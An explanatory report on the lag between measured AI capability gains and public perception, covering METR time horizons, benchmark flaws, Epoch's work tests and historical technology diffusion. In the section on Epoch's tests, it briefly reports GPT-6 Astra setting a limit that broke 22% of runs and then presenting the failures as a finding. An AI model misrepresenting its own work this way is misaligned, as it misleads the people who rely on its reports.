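# Why perceived AI progress lags measured capability gains, and how the lag affects risk response

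## What is being compared, and why the difference matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved on tests faster than people have adopted them, and by many accounts faster than most people have noticed. The perception lag is the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced systems and people believing that AI has it. The lag matters for risk because legislators, company boards and voters act on what they think AI can do, and if their beliefs are a year out of date, they may prepare for the wrong systems. The length of the lag is unsettled, and for some kinds of belief there may be hardly any lag.

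"AI progress" can mean four things, and a headline saying that AI has stalled could be true of one and false of the others. The first is capability, which is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that. Claims about the limits of AI are usually about frontier models, which are the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The second is use, which includes diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population or economy, and adoption intensity, how much the people who have it use it. The third is effects, or what has changed because of that use, such as output, jobs or prices. The fourth is belief, which is what people think about any of the other three.

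### Software engineering as an example

The evidence on all four is unusually good for software. On capability, METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In its revised estimates, METR (2026) put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at five hours and twenty minutes. The second figure could be anywhere from under three hours to about twelve, but the central estimates imply a ninetyfold rise in 32 months. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test suite had too few tasks that long. METR also cautions there that its tasks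 are "cleaner" than paid work, meaning that they are self-contained, well specified and easy for a computer to score.

Use has grown quickly too, but unevenly. Of the people in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) who use AI coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.) Daily use can still be shallow, so how much people rely on AI has to be measured separately. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of it outright, and they had written about 27% by hand without AI. Only around 22% of developers left more than four-fifths of their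 code to agents. That share was about a third in China, Japan and South Korea, and about 16% in Europe and the UK. These are self-reports in broad bands, but rounding would not explain differences that large.

People also hand some parts of the job to AI much more readily than others. In the Stack Overflow survey, 67% of respondents who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

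AI coding tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps grew but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller effects at later stages to the work humans still control, such as reviewing code and launching products. They cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor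 or users haven't found them yet.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. The firm paid for AI tools without limits. Output hardly moved when the announcement came. It rose by about 12% when a given developer began using AI, and kept climbing as that developer gained experience. Yet even at this firm, which He and colleagues regard as an unusually favourable site, output approached double only in the tenth month. By then the firm was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and each reviewer was handling twice as many as before.

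People can also overestimate how much AI helps. In a METR trial using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took roughly a fifth longer to finish tasks when they had AI tools, yet they thought AI was speeding them up (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026). That result is now old and should not be taken to describe the tools of late 2026. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but judged the data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably makes the measured speedup too low. It also shows how attached developers had become to the tools, which is evidence about their beliefs and habits but only weak evidence about their output.

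These numbers are in different units, so we can't say how many times faster capability has grown than use. But the example does show that a person can be right about one quantity and badly wrong about another. Someone who sees releases up 30% and infers that the models have improved modestly has underestimated capability. Inferring from a ninetyfold rise in time horizon that software firms now ship ninety times as much is the opposite mistake, and a bigger one. Software is also the most advanced application of generative AI, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the gaps between the four quantities may be quite different in fields such as medicine or law.

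### Lovely's argument of January 2025

*Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025), an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely that TIME published on January 8, argued that AI progress was continuing but had become invisible to most people. It was an early popular statement of the worry that belief was falling behind capability, and that this was dangerous.

In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and the press reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores on several of the hardest technical tests. According to Lovely, many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks, and around the same date the *Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and the *New York Times* ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

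His examples of hidden progress belong to that moment:

- On a set of PhD-level science questions, the best model in June 2023 barely beat chance. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had passed human experts in the relevant fields, and o3 improved on its score in December.
- On the verified version of SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, the top score went from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.
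- In a METR comparison from November 2024, AI agents beat human experts at machine-learning tasks over two hours of work. The median engineer won over longer stretches, although at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts.

These examples are now dated. METR later gave o3 a time horizon of about two hours, well under half that of Claude Opus 4.5. Lovely used the examples to argue that few people could notice a model getting better at graduate-level science, because few people do it. They did notice that chatbots still could not count the letters in "strawberry". He expected such visible failures to make the invisible gains easy to dismiss, so policymakers would stop paying attention and the United States would be unprepared. He added that many supporters and opponents of regulation believed the federal government would not impose rules without a warning shot,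 an event that reveals a serious AI danger while there is still time to act before a catastrophe. Such an event might never come, or officials might ignore it.

The evidence for Lovely's argument is uneven. He supported the rise in capability with test scores. For the claim that most people had missed it, he had a plausible mechanism and a few headlines, but no survey of what people believed. He said only that he feared policymakers would be caught out. He also sometimes conflated the four quantities. As evidence that the automation of software research and development appeared to be "well underway", he cited the Google chief executive's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which is a fact about use. His one measured example of AI changing scientific output was a paper on materials discovery by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT disowned the paper and TIME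 removed the reference. That left the essay with strong evidence of capability and little evidence of effects, and its critics would have said that AI's real-world record was roughly the same.

Lovely's own experience is decent evidence of the lag, since he covered AI for a living. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he recalled writing the previous June that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4, and said he now thought he had been wrong. He also granted that the sceptical news stories contained important reporting, and that the hidden gains might be smaller than the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

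### The perception lag in numbers

If a capability measure grows exponentially, a lag in time converts into an error in size. Suppose the measure doubles every *D* months, so that at month *t* it stands at *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*). A person whose beliefs are *L* months old takes it to be *C*(*t* − *L*). Divide the true value by the believed one and everything cancels except the lag:

understatement = 2^(*L*/*D*)

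The doubling time *D* of METR's time horizons is about seven months if the trend is fitted from 2019, and a little over four months if it is fitted from 2023. If beliefs are 12 months old, the time horizon has since grown by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, with seven-month doubling. If the shorter doubling time is rounded to four months, the factor is 2^(12/4), or 8.

| Age of beliefs | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
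|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times |

Real models allow a rough check of the formula. Someone who formed a view from o3 when it came out in April 2025, and kept it until Claude Opus 4.5 appeared about seven months later, would have been thinking of two-hour tasks when the estimate had reached five hours and twenty minutes, which is too low by a factor of about 2.6. For a seven-month lag, the formula gives a factor of 2 with the slower doubling and 3.4 with the faster.

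At a steady doubling rate, a person who stays a year behind is always wrong by the same factor, but the difference in hours keeps growing. If doubling speeds up, the factor grows too, even if people learn as quickly as before. A public that took a year to catch up in 2021 and still takes a year would be further off now.

One can also calculate the lag from the understatement, using *L* = *D* × log₂(understatement), but the result depends on the assumed doubling time. If people think frontier models can manage two-hour tasks when they can actually manage 16-hour tasks, they understate the models' capability by a factor of 8. Their beliefs are then 12 months out of date if capability doubles every four months, or 21 months out of date if it doubles every seven.

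All of this assumes a measure that can meaningfully double, and often there isn't one. A percentage score cannot keep doubling. SWE-Bench results rose about sixteenfold in the year Lovely described, but from 72% they could not double again. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but their doubling time is sensitive to the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, METR got 109 days with its old task suite and 89 days with its new one. With a one-year lag, the formula gives an understatement of about 10 times using the old suite and about 17 times using the new one, even though people's beliefs are the same in both cases. An eightfold error about task length also doesn't mean that AI is eight times as useful, or as dangerous, as people suppose. The formula is best for estimating orders of magnitude. It doesn't apply to people who overrate AI, like the developers in METR's 2025 trial, whose error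 did not come from outdated beliefs.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of surveyed US adults and 91% of surveyed Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This 52-point difference is an expectations gap, a difference between groups in what they forecast AI will be able to do by a given date. It does not measure a lag, because two groups could agree entirely about today's models and still differ this much in their forecasts for 2030.

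### Three questions to settle

Testing whether the lag is real requires knowing when AI gained a specific capability and when people came to believe it had. General impressions that AI has stalled or surged are not enough, because respondents may be thinking of AI's effects rather than its capabilities. For example, a manager who says that AI has changed little in the past year may be correctly describing her own firm.

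If there is a lag, it may have several causes. People may never use frontier models, or may use them only for tasks too easy to show any improvement. They may have tried AI once, been disappointed and not gone back. Or they may reasonably discount gains in test scores that have not yet shown up in finished work. In that last case, publicising more test scores would do little to change their minds, and evidence of practical effects would do more.

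Lovely's argument that the lag delays the response to risk holds only if officials are unaware of what AI can do and would act sooner if they knew. Either condition could be false. Officials may understand the models well and still do nothing because they lack votes or time, and a worried public may press for rules with only a vague idea of what the models can do. If AI policy is made this way, closing the perception lag would improve the content of the rules more than their timing.

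## Measuring how fast AI capability grows

Dating the arrival of a capability takes a test, and different tests give different speeds. Most claims about the pace of AI progress rest on a fixed benchmark, on an index that combines many benchmarks, or on METR's time horizons. (Some rankings count users' votes for the answer they prefer, which measures appeal more than capability.)

### Building a yardstick

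A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers run every model on the same tasks and report the share it gets right. Scores distinguish models best in the middle of the range, because models of different ability can all score near zero or near 100%. Scores on several very hard tests are now at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Even a much better model could hardly beat those scores.

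Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round the ceiling by combining many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A fitting procedure then finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. No model has to take every test. A new, harder benchmark can be added to the scale if some models have taken both it and older benchmarks. The drawback is that the units mean nothing outside the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. That two-point difference does not correspond to any particular amount of work.

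METR's time horizon has a unit that anyone can understand, namely hours of human work. METR obtains it in four steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, *t*.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating.
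3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the task's length: ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log₂ *t*₅₀ − log₂ *t*), where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. At *t* = *t*₅₀ the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%. That length is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take METR's human testers about two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so the horizon does not represent two hours of an experienced employee's work. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed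 at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Time horizons since 2025

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported a doubling time of about seven months. It also reported that models still could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the long-run doubling time hardly changed (the old tasks had given an interval of 162 to 223 days). For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days (with an interval of 129 to 211) to 131 days.

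The horizons themselves are much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Ajeya Cotra of METR noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

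METR then added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and published the results on November 20 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than specialists expected. In January, Cotra put the most likely horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

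The doubling time has held up well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the measurements of how long people took on the tasks, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend is unaffected. But the trend could be distorted if METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks, and there is not enough public data to tell whether it did.

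### Why the same models trace a line or a curve

Charts of ECI scores tend to rise steadily, while charts of time horizons curve sharply upwards. Much of this difference comes from the scale. In METR's formula, a model's success rate rises with the logarithm of its time horizon. If that logarithm rises at a constant rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

All the columns below describe the same hypothetical models, whose horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, with *β* = 1 for simplicity.

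| Month | Time horizon | log₂ of horizon in hours | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 95% | 27% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 99% | 73% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 99.8% | 88% |

Suppose someone at month 16 holds beliefs that date from month 8. She understates the horizon by a factor of four and success on four-hour tasks by 38 percentage points, but she understates success on 15-minute tasks by less than two points, which is too little to notice. Her beliefs are eight months old on all three measures. A claim such as "the public underestimates AI fourfold" therefore depends on the scale as much as on the public's beliefs. A perception lag is best stated in months, using the same test to date both the capability and the belief.

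Measuring capability in hours makes some sense because employers pay for labour by the hour, but it gives odd results if taken literally. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that gain was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The exponential growth in horizons may arise partly because a somewhat harder problem can take a person many times longer. The index is also partly arbitrary, because its assumed S-shaped curve determines how much capability a given rise in score represents.

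Even equal multiples of human task time may not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their models predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method did on all 12 of their scores. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change again among longer tasks. Of the existing tasks, 29% lack a valid human time and rely on an expert's estimate.

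Claims that progress is speeding up also depend on the scale. The most prominent recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were growing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses ECI points, so calling the pace twice as fast assumes that a point represents the same gain near the top of the index as it does lower down. Outsiders cannot check much of the rest of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

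### Whether tests exaggerate

If tests overstate how useful AI is, some of the apparent lag reflects accurate public judgment. But another common complaint about benchmarks is saturation, which hides progress once models reach the top of a test. A chart that flattens at 98% can make AI seem to have stalled even if it is still improving.

Contamination inflates scores when test questions or close copies get into the training data, because a model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also train towards a benchmark without copying it, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student to the SAT. METR keeps some tasks private and runs them only where the host stores no data, which protects against copying but not against heavy practice on similar public tasks.

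Automatic scoring is probably a bigger source of exaggeration. Evaluators like tasks that a program can mark because they are easy to repeat. Developers like them because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding and maths, needs a clear signal of success. So models get the most practice on the kind of work that tests cover best. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, for poor code quality or for breaking project conventions. METR likewise found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

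METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

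Naam (2026) makes the harshest comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, between horizons projected from benchmarks and figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 1, he projects a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

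These ratios are uncertain. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours; Naam estimated it by converting ECI scores into horizons. Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 80% success at any task length. Still, METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a gap of this size is not very surprising. If Naam is right that the gap is also widening, dividing every benchmark horizon by 33 will not correct for it.

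### One wording or many

Benchmark questions normally have one wording each, while users phrase the same question in many ways. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording on six benchmarks with more than twenty models. They generated alternative wordings automatically and kept those that AI judges accepted as equivalent. People who checked a sample agreed with the judges 97–98% of the time. The median question had seven to ten wordings, depending on the benchmark.

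If a model answers a question correctly under a share *A* of its wordings, then over *k* randomly chosen wordings its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *A*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *A*^*k*. Faghih and colleagues call the averages of these two chances over all questions Access@*k* and Reliable@*k*. A model that always answers half the questions correctly and never the other half averages 50%, and so does a model that answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Over five wordings, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

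Real models are less extreme, but the effect is large. For a median of 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, whether a model answered correctly depended on the wording. The median was 37% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 20–24% on two maths tests and a test of using software tools. Among 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by two points or less, the five-attempt measures of reliability and access ranked the pair in opposite orders 53% of the time. The most extreme pair was two versions of Meta's Llama whose averages were within 0.1 points of each other. The older version was 10.0 points better on reliability and 9.3 points worse on access.

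Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this. Faghih and colleagues compared how four models responded to repeated and reworded prompts. In 11 of 12 settings, rewording a prompt changed the outcome more often than repeating it did. Qwen-3 8B, for example, contradicted itself on TruthfulQA in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings.

Many of the models were small or already old, so the percentages may not carry over to the frontier models of late 2026. Whatever the exact percentages, an ordinary benchmark score overstates what users can depend on and understates what a persistent user can get from a model.

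### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has tried to measure usefulness more directly by giving models its own staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the output against a rubric it would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In the October 2026 round, which Hong and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

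Meeting 65% of the requirements for automation does not mean AI models are 65% of the way there, since they may have met the easier requirements first. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A human reviewer has to catch errors like that, which takes time.

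Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported the next round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of using models as graders.

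The most likely reason two models can tie on an index and differ by 17 points at work is that the index merges different strengths into one number. The previous versions of these models had different strengths. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on maths benchmarks but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch's work involves little competition maths and a lot of judgement, which few benchmarks measure. Some of the gap could also be chance, because grading by hand limits the number of tasks.

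Epoch's October finding that no model passed any task excludes a basic chart-making task. Epoch had removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, "no model passed any task" will stay true for longer than it should, so the removals also need to be counted as evidence of progress.

### Gains that flawed tests cannot explain

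The best evidence that AI can do more than score well on tests is its work on problems nobody had solved. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A computer has checked a version of each of these proofs line by line. The models could not have memorised the solutions, and nobody had simplified the problems to make them easier to score.

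The proofs are weaker evidence about ordinary work. Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where a program can verify the result, so these successes fit the pattern of models doing well on checkable tasks. A proof also counts in full however many attempts failed before it, so the proofs don't show how often the models succeed. They rule out the view that benchmark gains are mostly memorisation, but they are compatible with Epoch's finding that the same generation of models cannot be trusted to plan a research project.

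### Choosing a yardstick for a risk

A test for an AI risk should be based on what a system would have to do to cause the harm. It should count any result that would be enough in practice as a success. A risk that needs only one success calls for a different measure from a risk that arises when people depend on every answer.

| Risk | What matters in practice | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to break into computer systems | Whether one of many attempts works | At least one success in *k* attempts, with good tools and safeguards off |
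| Organisations act on AI output without checking it | Whether it works every time, however people ask | Success in all *k* attempts; time horizons at 80% or higher |
| AI speeds up AI research | Whether models can choose experiments as well as run them | Long-task horizons, expert-graded judgement tasks and records from inside AI companies |
| AI replaces workers | Whether an employer would accept the work without repairs | Real tasks graded to the employer's standard |

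An index such as the ECI is not enough on its own for any of these rows, though it is useful for ranking models and noticing when the trend changes. For cyberattacks, waiting until models pass Epoch's employee standard would be a serious mistake, because an attacker can discard 99 failed attempts and use the hundredth. For job losses, the opposite mistake is to rely on a single impressive result, which is little evidence of whether a firm can do without the person who checks the work.

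## Estimating how long use takes to follow: evidence from earlier technologies

Once a test has established when AI gained a capability, the next question is how long people take to use it. Economists have studied that delay since the 1950s, in technologies from seed corn to mobile phones, and their estimates range from two years to more than a century. The range is so wide partly because researchers have measured different delays. A technology has to reach a place, then potential users there have to adopt it, and usually only after that does it change how much they produce.

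### The logistic curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually traces an S over time. A few people start early, most follow within a fairly short period, and the last holdouts come in slowly. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*A*(*t*) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time *t*. *K* is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. The midpoint *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest, and *r* sets the speed of adoption.

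To see how long the main phase lasts, write *p* for *A*/*K*, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. Rearranging the formula gives

*r*(*t* − *t*₀) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is −2.2 when *p* is 10% and +2.2 when *p* is 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*r*.

Suppose 80% of firms will eventually adopt a tool, *r* is 0.5 per year and the midpoint falls in year 8. Adoption then takes 4.4/0.5 = 8.8 years to rise from 8% of all firms (a tenth of the ceiling) to 72% (nine-tenths).

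Forecasting with the curve is much harder than describing the past with it. At the start, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so growth is nearly exponential, *K* × exp(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). A lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint then gives almost the same numbers as a higher ceiling with a later midpoint. The table compares the tool above with one that only 40% of firms will ever want.

| Year | Adoption if the ceiling is 80% | Adoption if the ceiling is 40% |
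|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 40% | 27% |
| 12 | 70% | 37% |

After four years the two tools are one percentage point apart, a gap too small for most surveys to detect. Rapid early growth in AI use is therefore weak evidence about where that use will level off.

### Hybrid corn

The economist Zvi Griliches brought the logistic curve into the study of technology. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted it to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each American state and crop-reporting district, which let him describe each area by its starting date, slope and ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained the differences between areas mainly by profit.

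Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing area, so the seed reached different places years apart. Hybrids made up 10% of the corn in parts of Iowa by 1936, but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. Southern farmers adopted hybrids later partly because good ones for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they expected the most profit.

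Once farmers could buy suitable seed, how fast they adopted it depended on how much they stood to gain. Hybrids yielded 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers with larger harvests gained more corn. Areas with high yields and large corn acreages per farm switched fastest. A slope of 1.00 in Griliches's units (*r* = 1) means that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years. At a slope of 0.5, this took eight years. Even enthusiastic farmers rarely planted all their corn with hybrids the first time they tried them.

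The level at which adoption stopped rising also varied. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100%, but the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota had levelled off at 30–60%, because the seed was not profitable on much of the land there.

A profession that seems slow to adopt AI may, like the Alabama farmers, lack a version suited to its needs. A hospital and a software firm can get the same frontier model on the same day, but there may not yet be a product that works with the hospital's records and rules.

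### How long technologies take to reach a country

In a broader sample, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that 166 countries adopted 15 major technologies of the past two centuries an average of 45 years after invention. The 2008 draft, which breaks the results down by technology, put the mean at 47 years and the median at 35. The US figures below are the average lag minus the draft's estimate of how far the US was ahead of the average.

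| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | US lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 years | 10 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

A technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that this trend has to end. If it had continued from the internet's eight-year lag, the lag would have reached zero for anything invented after about 2002.

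The data are also biased toward short lags for the newest technologies. The series stop in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn used only cases with more than ten annual observations, so a country that first got the internet in 1998 could not be in the sample. The longest internet lags they report are about 11 years, close to the maximum the sample allowed. The long-run decline in lags is still probably real, since it was almost equally steep before and after 1950.

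*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. Newer technologies usually had shorter lags, with large exceptions. Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954 in their data, but the average lag was 56 years for solar power and 14 for transplants. The shortest lag was two years, for 4G, but it is based on people living within range of a 4G network, whether or not they used it.

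These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it then takes to spread there. By that standard AI has already reached most of the world, so the 41- and 45-year figures don't predict how long firms will take to integrate it into their work.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do.

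A logistic curve of adoption can miss growth in how much each adopter uses a technology, because a household with one light bulb and a household with an electric oven each count as one adopter. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively they are used. The share of people with access to an AI model could likewise level off while the amount of work they give it keeps growing.

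### Why electric motors took forty years to transform factories

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of a technology taking a long time to have an effect. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compares the slow productivity gains from electric power with those from computers.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electricity replaced. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole factory.

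Factories electrified in three steps:

1. From the 1880s, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The power came from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.
2. Under "group drive", several motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. This reduced friction and the waste of turning shafts for idle machines, but firms often just added the motors to the equipment they already had.
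3. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-storey buildings. Materials moved through faster, and a firm could alter one department without shutting down the others.

The large gains came when firms redesigned whole factories around individual motors. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain it.

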